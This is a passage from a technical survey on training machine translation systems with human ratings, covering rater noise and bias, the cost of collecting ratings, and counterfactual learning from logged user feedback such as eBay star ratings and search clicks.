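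Reducing random rater noise further requires more ratings or better ones. The standard deviation of an average of *n* independent ratings is σ/√n, so halving the noise takes four times as many ratings, and reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. The last two rows of the table both use four ratings, but rating four different translations once each gives a much better estimate than rating one translation four times, because it also averages out the randomness in which translations the model samples. Repeated ratings of the same translation are still useful for measuring how unreliable the raters are.

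The number of ratings needed also depends on how much the translations differ in quality. In the example, B is 0.3 points better than A. A common rule of thumb treats a difference as reliable if it is at least twice its standard error, which here takes about six ratings per translation. If the translations were only 0.05 points apart, each would need 200. Training therefore becomes more expensive as the policy improves and its translations become closer in quality.

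### Training with simulated rater noise

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this matters in a full translation system. They trained neural systems to translate TED talk transcripts from German and Chinese into English, then continued training with simulated ratings. To simulate each rating, they took the BLEU score of a single translated sentence as its true quality and distorted the score in ways that imitate human raters.

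They used a learned baseline, like the Maryland team's critic in the 2017 competition. If V is the critic's prediction of the final score, the update for the word at position *t* is

(R(y) − V(y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)) ∇log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

and the system adds up these updates over all the words. The critic itself learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings that arrive. Nguyen and colleagues had first tried a critic that predicts a separate value for every possible next word, but couldn't get reasonable results. Such a critic tends to overestimate words that the policy rarely uses, and with one rating per sentence it gets little information to correct this. Predicting a single number at each position is an easier task and needs fewer parameters.

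They first ran the system on undistorted scores, with one pass through about 165,000 sentences in each language. They compared the results with one pass of ordinary training on reference translations for the same sentences.

| BLEU measure | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Translations produced during training, at the start | 38.26 | 32.79 |
| Change after training on scores | +2.82 | +1.08 |
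| Change after training on references | +0.07 | +0.36 |
| Separate test set, at the start | 24.94 | 13.73 |
| Change after training on scores | +1.82 | +0.86 |
| Change after training on references | +1.48 | +1.18 |

(The first three rows average the scores of single sentences, and the last three use the usual BLEU for a whole test set, so the two groups aren't comparable.)

Training on scores and training on references worked about equally well on the test sets, which contained no training sentences. Scores seem far more useful in the upper half of the table, but over 95% of the rated sentences had already appeared in the systems' supervised training, so the systems had little left to learn from another pass over their references. The comparison on rated sentences was more clearly misleading for systems that had made only one pass through the supervised data. For translation from German,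 training on scores raised these systems' average for the rated sentences by 7.07 points but their test score by only 1.61, while training on references raised the test score by 3.94.

To imitate noisy raters, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translations that several workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk had rated. The workers saw a reference and one machine translation and judged how well the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers took the average rating of each translation as its true score, *s*, and fitted the standard deviation of individual ratings on a 100-point scale:

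σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 for s below 50, and σ(s) = 67 − 0.67s otherwise

Raters agree most about very good and very bad translations and least about those in the middle. A translation with an average score of 50 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80. At an average of 38, about where the German system started, the standard deviation is 24 points, close to the 0.25 in the three-candidate example. At 90, it is only 7 points. If the example used these varying standard deviations, the variance due to raters would fall from 0.039 to 0.018, mostly because raters would agree more about the best translation.

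The simulated rating was a random draw from a normal distribution with this standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training with 0.1 to 5 times the human variance. At a fifth of the human variance, the noise did no measurable harm. At the full human variance, the improvement in BLEU during training fell by about 30% for both languages. With more noise, the improvement shrank quickly, although the systems still ended up better than they had started. Averaging five independent ratings divides their variance by five, so a developer would need roughly five human ratings of each translation to avoid measurable harm.

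Coarse rating scales harmed training much less. The researchers simulated them by rounding each score to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced levels. Even a choice between 0 and 1 improved the systems by at least a point, and six or more levels worked as well as exact scores. Rounding to six levels has little effect because it moves a score by at most 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is small compared with human noise of around 0.24. Asking raters for a score out of 100 instead of a few stars would therefore gain little as long as they are this inconsistent.

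Harsh and generous scoring mostly did little harm too. The researchers simulated it by raising each score to a power, ρ. A power above 1 lowers all the scores between 0 and 1, and a power below 1 raises them. Most values of ρ preserved at least 90% of the improvement. The exception was ρ = 4, which reduced the improvement by 35% for Chinese. It turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008, so mediocre translations become almost indistinguishable from terrible ones.

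The simulation gave every rater the same harshness and made the noise depend only on the score. Real raters differ in harshness and in which errors they mind, and some sentences are confusing however well they are translated. The fitted noise came from people who could see a reference translation, which users of a live service don't have. The simulation also applied a measure of noise in human ratings to BLEU scores, which are on a different scale. The 30% is therefore an estimate for one kind of noise, and real users could do more harm or less.

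### Errors that do not average out

All these calculations assume that raters' errors cancel out on average. If they don't, the ratings are biased, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias.

Some biases are harmless. If every rater scores every translation 0.2 points too low, the baseline also falls by 0.2 and the average update stays the same. If only some raters are harsh, a translation's rating depends partly on who rates it. This adds random noise, which standardising each rater's scores can remove.

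A bias towards a particular kind of translation is more serious. Suppose that the raters in the three-candidate example don't know German. They can't tell that A, "Violent weather over the capital", leaves out the thunderstorm, so they rate it 0.95 instead of 0.6 because it reads well. The average updates to A, B and C change from −0.005, +0.087 and −0.082 to +0.0825, +0.0345 and −0.117. Training will at first make both A and B more probable, but eventually the policy will produce A every time. More ratings from these raters won't correct this, because they will have the same bias.

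Measures of agreement don't detect a bias that all raters share. If none of them can read the source, they may still agree on the wrong translation. Checking whether each rater gives the same answer twice has a similar weakness, because a rater can repeat the same mistake. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed translations that seemed to have been marked for errors already, but the researchers had planted some of the marks where no earlier rater had found a mistake. One English-to-German rater left 78.8% of these false marks unchanged. Planting false marks can identify such a rater when repeating questions might not.

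Approve-or-reject feedback can still improve a model when its errors are biased. Suppose that users give a thumbs-up to 70% of good translations and 10% of bad ones. If a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down 0, good translations earn 0.7 on average and bad ones earn 0.1. The difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for error-free ratings, so the average update points in the right direction but is 60% as long. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this difference, called J, to measure how far a checker is from random guessing. If J is zero, the ratings contain no information, and if it is negative, the model learns to produce bad translations.

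Experiments with large language models, which used automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics instead of human ratings, only partly support this optimistic picture. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found results consistent with the prediction that errors mainly slow learning down as long as the reward remains informative. However, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, and accuracy already suffered when 20% to 30% of the data was noisy. Both findings can be true, because training runs have a limited length and a model that learns more slowly ends up worse. Wrong labels may also do more harm than random errors, because a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up.

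A developer who knows how often raters make each kind of error can correct the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that estimates these error rates and adjusts the rewards so that they are right on average. In the thumbs-up example, a thumbs-up would count as 1.5 and a thumbs-down as −0.17. Good translations would then earn an average of 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or about 1, and bad ones about 0. The correction amplifies the noise too, so it doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed, but it can put raters with different error rates on the same scale. To estimate those rates, the developer needs some translations whose true quality is known.

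Even experts may not provide such a standard. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of raters of the same English-to-Russian translations. The raters in the 2024 WMT evaluation marked 0.65 errors per passage. In-house evaluators with very good English marked 3.34 using practically the same procedure, and professional translators marked 4.66 using a more detailed one. A system trained on the WMT judgments would have received no penalty for most of the errors the professionals found.

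Averaging scores from more raters didn't remove the difference between in-house evaluators and professionals. When Popov and colleagues had three in-house evaluators judge each passage instead of one, the scores became more stable but barely changed. The human translation went from 73.0 to 72.9 out of 100 and stayed in third place, behind two machine systems. The professionals gave it 83.9 and ranked it first, although, unlike the in-house evaluators, they averaged separate ratings for accuracy and fluency.

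Some of these disagreements have no right answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) argues that people can disagree about a model's output because they weigh different values against each other, and that training usually treats their disagreement as noise around one true preference. For example, the professionals gave the best machine system, Dubformer, 83.7 for accuracy and 84.1 for fluency, and the human translation 80.8 and 87.1. If accuracy and fluency count equally, the human translation scores higher by less than 0.1 points. A slightly higher weight for accuracy puts Dubformer ahead, and a policy trained on that score would learn to give up some fluency for accuracy.

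## What it costs to collect enough ratings

If people supply every reward, the cost of a training run is the product of three numbers:

cost = number of sampled outputs × ratings per output × price per rating

Researchers who call ratings cheap usually mean the price of a single rating, while those who call them prohibitively expensive mean that price multiplied by the number of outputs to be rated. Both can be right because that number varies so much between tasks.

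### How many rewards a training run uses

Christiano and colleagues were concerned with systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their Atari players trained for 50 million timesteps, and a game can supply a reward at every timestep. People gave only 5,500 judgments per game, each comparing two clips of 25 timesteps (less than two seconds of play), so they saw at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the total. A reward model trained on their comparisons supplied the rewards. For the simulated robots, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward.

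Each comparison took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. At the same speed and wage, comparing all 50 million timesteps from one run of one game in pairs of clips would take 1,000 hours and cost about $7,250. Judging every timestep separately would take 50,000 hours and cost more than $360,000.

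A system that writes text usually gets one reward for a whole output, so it needs far fewer rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors provided the human judgments for InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built on its GPT-3 language model. They ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,207 training prompts, or about 133,000 to 299,000 outputs in all. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to score the policy's outputs during reinforcement learning. Each run lasted 256,000 episodes. In each episode, the policy answered one of about 31,000 prompts and received one reward.

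The run therefore used about eight rewards for every prompt whose outputs people had ranked, and roughly one for every ranked output. This gap is far smaller than the one in the Atari experiments. If OpenAI had wanted only one trained model, direct ratings would have required about as much reading as the rankings did.

The reward model saved more work because OpenAI could reuse it. OpenAI used the same one to train policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and tried two versions of the training objective. Six runs of this length would use about 1.5 million rewards, not counting runs to test settings. With direct ratings, people would have to start again for every run, because each new policy produces outputs nobody has rated.

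Sampling several outputs for each prompt, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer's best method did, requires even more ratings. If a policy sampled 16 answers to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, a single pass would need almost 500,000 rewards.

### The price of one judgment

Simple judgments of short texts can cost less than ten cents each. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers on the crowdsourcing site Prolific earned £9 an hour labelling TikTok comments to train a hate speech detector. Each label cost 8.3 cents, including the site's fees. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that it cost £0.41 in total to have three crowd workers label the same example, or about £0.14 per label.

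Careless workers raise the price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a project in which people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers nominally cost 41 cents per example, but the researchers also had to pay workers whose answers they discarded, so each usable example cost 93 cents. Local students, at 69 cents, were cheaper in the end. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler similarly filtered their translation raters for consistency, and keeping eight of 16 doubles the price of each remaining rating.

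Judging chatbot responses takes longer because there is more to read. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute, on average, to choose between two responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts each comparison at 10 seconds to five minutes and $0.10 to $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison for labour alone, based on the cost of an earlier project. It also estimates that language models can generate and judge a pair of responses for one or two cents.

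Once someone has read the responses, giving more detailed feedback may take little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people compared long answers to deliberately difficult questions. Choosing between answers took 419 seconds, and choosing and marking passages took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. The marks yielded about ten training comparisons instead of one. Asking people to explain their judgments adds much more time. In PERSONAJUDGE, talking through each judgment took another four and a half to five minutes.

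It is less clear whether people find it easier to score one output or compare two. The translation students in the previous section slightly preferred comparisons. But in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), people who judged the behaviour of simulated systems found individual ratings less demanding and less frustrating than comparisons.

Selecting raters carefully doesn't guarantee that they will agree, either. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors a screening test, partly to find people whose rankings matched the researchers'. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that hadn't taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time.

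### Scores and marked errors in translation

WMT has used three main protocols in recent human evaluations. In direct assessment, the rater gives a translation a score from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained expert marks every error and records its type and severity. A common formula subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error. In error span annotation (ESA), a compromise between the two, the rater marks errors as major or minor without recording their type, then gives a score from 0 to 100.

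In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested ESA and MQM on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and a human translator. They asked some raters to repeat the task two months later.

| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Translators or bilingual speakers | Trained experts |
| Median time per paragraph | 29 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Correlation between different raters' scores | 0.48 | 0.28 |
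| Correlation between the same rater's scores | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The MQM experts earned twice as much per hour, so a typical MQM judgment cost about 2.6 times as much as an ESA judgment. Kocmi and colleagues didn't time direct assessment, but they estimate that an MQM judgment can cost up to ten times as much as a direct assessment.

ESA has better agreement figures than MQM, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the two groups of MQM raters used different software, and one group marked about seven times as many errors as the other. When Kocmi and colleagues compared only the order of the scores, the MQM raters were slightly more consistent with themselves than the ESA raters were.

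Low agreement on individual paragraphs matters less when ranking systems, because each system's score is an average over many paragraphs. ESA ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as the conference's own MQM evaluation. Direct reward training uses the score of each output, so it has no such average to rely on at each step.

Rating times also vary widely with the texts and the raters. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professionals evaluate English-to-Japanese translations of news, social media posts and videos. With standard ESA, the professionals averaged 151 seconds per passage, five times the median in the English-to-German study.

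A less reliable rating protocol can be better value for training than the most reliable one. In the three-candidate example, an update from one ordinary rating has a variance of 0.077 after subtracting the baseline. A perfectly consistent expert would reduce this only to 0.038, because sampling translations would still add randomness. Two ordinary ratings of different samples would do the same, so the expert's rating is worth about twice as much as an ordinary one. If it costs ten times as much, the same money could buy ten ordinary ratings and reduce the variance to 0.008.

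This calculation assumes that ordinary raters' errors cancel out, but Kocmi and colleagues note that direct assessment tends to reward fluency more than accuracy. Experts are a better investment when cheaper raters consistently miss the same kinds of error, as they seem to have done in Popov and colleagues' English-to-Russian comparison. Quantity also failed to make up for quality in the Skywork project, which trained reward models and found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set barely improved the model.

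### The bill for a whole run

At Prolific's rate of £9 an hour, or about $12, thirty seconds of work costs ten cents before fees. The table shows what four training runs would cost at this rate and at $1.40 per rating, roughly the middle of the higher estimate for comparing chatbot responses. These costs are hypothetical because three of the runs used simulated scores and the InstructGPT run used a reward model.

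| Training run | Rewards | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $1.40 each | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED translation by Nguyen and colleagues, one language | 165,000 | $16,500 | $231,000 | 1,375 |
| InstructGPT, one policy | 256,000 | $25,600 | $358,400 | 2,133 |
| Neural News Commentary system by Kreutzer and colleagues | 755,000 | $75,500 | $1.06 million | 6,292 |
| Full stream of the 2017 competition | 1,297,974 | $129,797 | $1.82 million | 10,816 |

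Ten cents per rating is probably too little for InstructGPT, whose outputs could be long, and $1.40 is probably too much for a single translated sentence. All the figures assume one rating per output. Simulations by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that roughly five are needed to make the noise in human ratings harmless, which would raise the InstructGPT bill to between $128,000 and $1.8 million.

A large company could afford any of these runs once, but developers rarely get the learning rate, baseline and other settings right the first time. Each new attempt would need its own ratings. Ten attempts at the News Commentary run would cost $755,000 even at ten cents a rating.

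Ratings also need to be compared in cost with reference translations. At ten cents each, the News Commentary system's nearly 19 ratings per training sentence would cost about $1.90. Training on references needed only one translation per sentence, which could be reused on every pass, and it reached a higher BLEU score. In this case, ratings would save money only if a reference cost more than about $1.90, or 9.5 cents a word for a 20-word sentence, and the resulting system would still score lower. Ratings make more sense when a system needs only a few per sentence.

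### Costs that no invoice shows

A live service may pay nothing for ratings, but most users don't give any. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where a language model comments on research papers. Across 1,360 reviews, users voted up 1.5% of the comments and voted down 1.0%, so at most one comment in 40 received a vote. At that rate, collecting 256,000 ratings would require showing users more than 10 million outputs.

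Users who give feedback may not be typical. Positive feedback appeared in only 1.25% of the user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), because satisfied users often end the conversation. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found extremely negative messages in about 0.2% of turns with a coding assistant and extremely positive ones in about 0.03%. The assistant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produced far less data than the sentiment in users' messages. On the paper-review website, however, favourable votes outnumbered unfavourable ones by 1.44 to 1. The direction of the imbalance depends on the product, so a developer can't apply one standard correction.

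Some reactions also reflect only one aspect of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) warns that a reward model trained on "love" reactions would overweight positive tone if developers used it alone. Users may also blame the system for faults elsewhere. About 6% of the comments that users voted down on the paper-review website came from errors in reading the uploaded file.

Exploration also means that users see worse outputs while the system is learning. If one user in 40 left a rating, a service would have to show 1.6 million translations to collect the 40,000 ratings that the Maryland team's learner needed to recover its original quality. Some users might leave before the service improved. A developer could limit the harm by exploring with only a small share of users, but collecting the ratings would take longer.

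Training also has to wait for people to rate outputs. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. At that pace, 256,000 judgments would take between one and a half and two and a half years. If simpler instructions let a team of 40 people each rate one output a minute, they would need about 107 hours, or roughly three working weeks.

Even this assumes that raters are available whenever the policy has new outputs. InstructGPT processed 512 outputs before each round of updates, so 40 raters would spend about 13 minutes on every batch and then wait for the next. In practice, Christiano and colleagues saw irregular progress on one robot task because a contractor didn't follow the usual schedule. They also suspected that uneven labelling in their Atari experiments concentrated the comparisons in a few parts of the game.

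### Ways to use fewer ratings

Developers can reduce these costs and still use each person's rating as the reward for the output that person saw. The simplest way is to stop collecting ratings early. In the 2017 competition, most of the learning happened in the first 100,000 sentences. At ten cents a rating, stopping there would cost $10,000 instead of almost $130,000, but the system would miss any slower improvement after that.

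Developers could also use each rating for several updates, but the policy gradient assumes that the current policy produced the rated output. After each update, the old ratings apply to outputs from a slightly different policy, so the estimated direction of improvement becomes less accurate. InstructGPT's training used each batch only once, but its rewards cost almost nothing to produce.

Larger batches mainly save time. With 5,120 outputs per batch instead of 512, the same 256,000 ratings would produce 50 rounds of updates instead of 500. Raters would wait for updates less often, and the random error in each round would fall by a factor of about three. But people would also rate more mistakes that an earlier update might have corrected. Larger batches reduce the total number of ratings only if the steadier updates let the developer take larger update steps.

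Showing raters several translations of the same text together can reduce the time each rating takes. Zouhar and colleagues tested this with a revised version of ESA, in which raters still scored every translation separately. The average time per translated passage fell 31%, from 77.8 seconds with one translation on the screen to 53.7 seconds with three. Four translations took slightly longer per passage than three. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation also fell, from 20 points to 17 on the 100-point scale, although raters became no more consistent with themselves.

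Rating several translations of a sentence together suits a policy that samples several per sentence, because the rater has to read the source only once. However, the scores are not completely independent. A translation received about half a point less, on average, when a better one appeared beside it. The same budget also covers fewer different source sentences.

Automatic suggestions save raters little time. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, raters who corrected error marks from an automatic system still had to read both the source and the translation, and they worked only 12% faster than raters starting from scratch for Chinese to English and 2% faster for English to German.

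A more ambitious approach is to ask people only about uncertain cases. In the TikTok study, 530 labels for comments selected this way cost $44, compared with $316 for 3,800 labels. The classifier in that study could reuse the same labels throughout training, but a policy keeps producing new outputs, so the developer has to keep choosing which ones to send to raters.

Suppose that in the three-candidate example the system estimates that translation A is about average and never asks anyone to rate it. This halves the number of ratings, because the policy samples A half the time. The average updates to A, B and C hardly change, from −0.005, +0.087 and −0.082 to −0.0025, +0.0855 and −0.083. But if raters would actually give A only 0.3 instead of 0.6, no rating would ever correct the estimate, and the system would keep producing A about half the time, at least at first.

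To guard against this, the system could request a rating for A one time in five and multiply the resulting update by five. This would make the average update correct again, but it would also multiply any noise in those ratings by five.

Knowing which cases are uncertain is also hard. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. White and colleagues used a similar method to choose clips for simulated raters. Both projects used the answers to train a reward model. Selecting cases this way requires a model that predicts ratings, and a developer who has built one could also use its predictions as rewards.

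## Training on ratings logged by a live translation service

A live service generally stores its users' ratings and trains on them later, partly because some ratings are malicious or careless. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, add that updating the system after every rating would slow the service down and expose the public to untested versions. Such a service also shows users only its most probable translation, to avoid giving them worse ones, so its log contains no ratings of the alternatives.

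Researchers use the term "counterfactual learning" for training on such a log because the developer wants to know what ratings a new system would have received if it had been running instead of the old one.

### What the log leaves out

If the old system had sampled its translations at random, the log could answer this question. Suppose that it produced the three translations of "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" with the probabilities used earlier: 0.5 for A ("Violent weather over the capital"), 0.3 for B ("Heavy thunderstorm over the capital") and 0.2 for C ("Heavy thunderstorm under the capital"). A new policy that produces B with a probability of 0.6 would use it twice as often, so each logged rating of B should count double. This method, inverse propensity scoring, estimates the new policy's expected reward as

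V = (1/n) Σ Rₜ p(yₜ | xₜ) / p₀(yₜ | xₜ)

The log has *n* entries. Entry *t* consists of a source sentence xₜ, the translation yₜ that the user saw, and its rating Rₜ. The new policy gives this translation probability p, and the old system gave it p₀.

When the old system always shows A, p₀ is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. No weighting can make up for ratings of B that don't exist. What remains of the formula is an objective that Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, call deterministic propensity matching, or DPM:

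V = (1/n) Σ Rₜ p(yₜ | xₜ)

DPM can give the worse of two policies the higher score. Users would rate A 0.6, B 0.9 and C 0.2, so a policy that produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has a true expected reward of 0.74. DPM counts only A and scores this policy 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A policy that always produces A scores 0.60, which is also its true expected reward.

Lawrence and colleagues prove that DPM reaches its maximum when the new policy gives every logged translation with a positive rating a probability of 1. The new system then copies the old one, including translations that users disliked. In online training without a baseline, better translations of a sentence gain more probability than bad ones. The log has only one translation of each sentence, so a bad translation has no better one to compete with for probability.

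### Reweighting and predicted ratings

The first remedy is to divide by the total probability that the policy gives to the logged translations:

V = Σ Rₜ p(yₜ | xₜ) / Σ p(yₜ | xₜ)

This reweighted DPM is a weighted average of the logged ratings. Suppose a log contains translations of three different sentences, rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The table shows the values of the two objectives for five possible policies.

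| Probabilities of the translations rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 | DPM | Reweighted DPM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.567 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.150 | 0.900 |

When the worst translation becomes more probable, DPM rises but reweighted DPM falls. The slope of the reweighted objective with respect to the probability of translation *t* is (Rₜ − V) / Σ p, where the current weighted average, V, acts as a baseline.

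The last row shows a new problem, however. As the policy improves, the average rises past 0.6, and the translation rated 0.6 starts to lose probability too. Reweighted DPM reaches its maximum when every translation below the top rating has zero probability, even one that users rated 0.89. Lawrence and colleagues also point out that nothing controls where the freed probability goes, so it may go to a translation worse than the logged one. Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early, when quality on separate validation data begins to fall.

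The doubly controlled objective adds a reward model trained on the log. With Q for its predictions, the objective is

V = (1/n) Σ [ (Rₜ − c Q(xₜ, yₜ)) p̄(yₜ | xₜ) + c Σ Q(xₜ, y) p(y | xₜ) ]

The inner sum covers all candidate translations *y* of the sentence, including those no user has seen. The part before it corrects the reward model's error on the one translation that has a real rating. p̄ is the translation's probability divided by the average probability of all the logged translations, the same reweighting as before. The constant *c* controls how much the predictions count. Developers can set it to 1 or to the value that minimises variance, which is the covariance of ratings and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions.

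In the thunderstorm example, suppose the reward model predicts 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C. With *c* = 1 and without the reweighting, the policy that favours B scores (0.6 − 0.7) × 0.3 + (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.69. The policy that always produces A scores −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.60. The better policy now scores higher, even though nobody has rated B. If the reward model had wrongly predicted 0.95 for C, training would have favoured C.

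The reward model can make some estimate of B's rating because B shares words with logged translations of other sentences. The old system may never have used "thunderstorm" for this headline, but it probably used the word in other translations, and users rated those. Lawrence and colleagues call this implicit exploration. Varied inputs partly make up for the lack of varied outputs, as other researchers had already found in online advertising.

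### Results with simulated ratings

Lawrence and colleagues tested these objectives on two statistical translation systems. They logged the most probable translation of each training sentence and simulated its rating with BLEU.

| | German to English, TED talks | French to English, news |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the log | 122,000 | 30,000 |
| BLEU before training on the log | 22.76 | 25.27 |
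| Gain with reweighted DPM | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| Gain with the doubly controlled objective, *c* = 1 | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| Gain with the doubly controlled objective, best *c* | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| BLEU after tuning on references | 25.58 | 28.08 |

On TED talks, the best method closed over 70% of the gap to the system tuned on references. Its reward model's predictions for single sentences were off by 15 BLEU points on average, but the errors largely cancelled out, so the average prediction was within one point of the average score.

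The lack of exploration also did little harm. When the old system sampled its translations, the best gain on TED talks was 2.09 points, compared with 2.02 without sampling. But these systems had only 12 to 14 weights to adjust, and each weight affects the translation of every sentence, so what the system learns from one sentence carries over to others more easily than in a neural network with millions of parameters.

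A log proved less useful for predicting how good a new system would be. Lawrence and colleagues used 10,000 translations sampled from the old system to estimate the BLEU score of the system tuned on references. For German, the three estimates were between 4 and 8 points too high. For French, they ranged from 7.8 points too low to 6.6 too high, and the best was off by less than a point. The two systems differed by only about three points, so a developer who relied on these estimates could easily have released the worse one.

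### Star ratings at eBay

Kreutzer and colleagues applied the same objectives to neural translation, using ratings from real shoppers. They had about 148,000 star ratings of 69,412 product titles, which eBay's system had translated from English to Spanish. Shoppers had rated about a third of the titles more than once, and the researchers averaged these ratings. More than half of the titles had an average of five stars.

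Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the translations. Their average ratings were almost uncorrelated with the shoppers' (−0.05). The experts also hardly agreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. (Kappa treats 4 stars against 5 as the same disagreement as 1 against 5, so it isn't comparable with the alphas for the translation students.) No set of ratings could have closely matched ratings this inconsistent, so the low correlation alone doesn't prove that the shoppers were wrong.

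Three other annotators saw the shoppers' ratings of 2,000 titles and only had to say whether they agreed. They were more consistent, with a kappa of 0.45, and by majority vote they accepted just 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. One rejected rating gave a single star to the translated title of a packet of bean seeds, which the experts had rated 4.66 on average. The first rating seems too low and the second too high, since the Spanish title leaves "Bean Bush" in English and turns the varieties Purple King and Green Top Crop into "púrpura y verde Top Crop King".

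Shoppers also had no instructions on what the stars meant. Some may have rated the product, its photograph or the whole purchase instead of the translation, and Kreutzer and colleagues couldn't rule out malicious ratings. Most of the original titles are strings of keywords, so it's hard to say what a good translation would be.

The researchers started with a neural system already trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs, none of them product titles, and trained it further. The table gives BLEU and the translation edit rate (TER), which measures how much editing a translation would need to match the reference, so lower TER is better.

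| Training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Reweighted DPM, real stars | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| Reweighted DPM, shuffled stars | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Doubly controlled objective, real stars | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Logged translations as training text, all titles | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Logged translations as training text, random selection | 34.16 | 48.12 |
| Logged translations as training text, five-star titles only | 34.35 | 47.99 |

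Training on the star ratings didn't improve the system. Shuffling the ratings among translations of different titles gave exactly the same BLEU score, so the ratings provided no useful signal for this training objective.

The doubly controlled objective left BLEU almost unchanged and made TER much worse. Its reward model had learned very little, and its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with the shoppers' ratings on validation data. Training still raised the average predicted rating by 1.49 points from 53.93 because the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults, which is a small case of overoptimisation.

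To find out whether the methods or the ratings were to blame, Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the training on about 62,000 product titles with simulated ratings. Reweighted DPM reached 30.19 BLEU, and the doubly controlled objective reached 31.11. With shuffled ratings, the score was 28.20. The reward model's correlation with the simulated ratings was 0.88. So the methods work when the ratings are informative, although the comparison is imperfect because the starting system had produced the logged translations itself in the simulation, while the star ratings applied to translations from eBay's production system.

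The large gains came when the researchers ignored the ratings and trained on the logged translations as if they were references. They combined supervised training with a step that samples five new translations of each title and rewards those that resemble the logged translation. This raised BLEU by about six points. Keeping only the five-star titles worked no better than keeping a random selection of the same size, and using every title gave the highest score.

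The system had learned the vocabulary and style of product titles from eBay's production system. Without the random selection, the result for five-star titles would have seemed to show that user ratings helped. A company would probably gain much less by retraining its production system on its own log, because that system already produces the translations in the log.

### Search clicks as a signal

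Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with searches. When a shopper types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds matching products and translates their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicks on a title, eBay can store the query with the title and its translation.

For example, a shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a translated title that contained "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. The translation was understandable, but "candado" would have suited this shopper better. The researchers measured how well a title matched the shopper's wording with query recall, the share of the query's words that appear in the title. Here it is 0.5, because the title contains "bicicleta" but not "candado".

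They removed cases where the query was the same in both languages, or where more than 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection. During training, they sampled several translations of each title and rewarded individual words that matched the query, allowing for some spelling differences. They also used supervised training on the logged translations, because otherwise the system would have learned to produce only query words.

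| System | Query recall |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 45.96 |
| eBay's logged translations | 65.33 |
| Trained on logged text from the star ratings | 62.92 |
| Trained on logged text from the searches | 63.21 |
| Trained on logged text from the searches, with rewards for matching words | 68.12 |

Query recall rose by 22 points. About 17 of these came from training on the logged text, and the rewards added the other five or so. With the rewards, the system also outperformed the production system whose translations it had learned from, which it had not done by copying alone.

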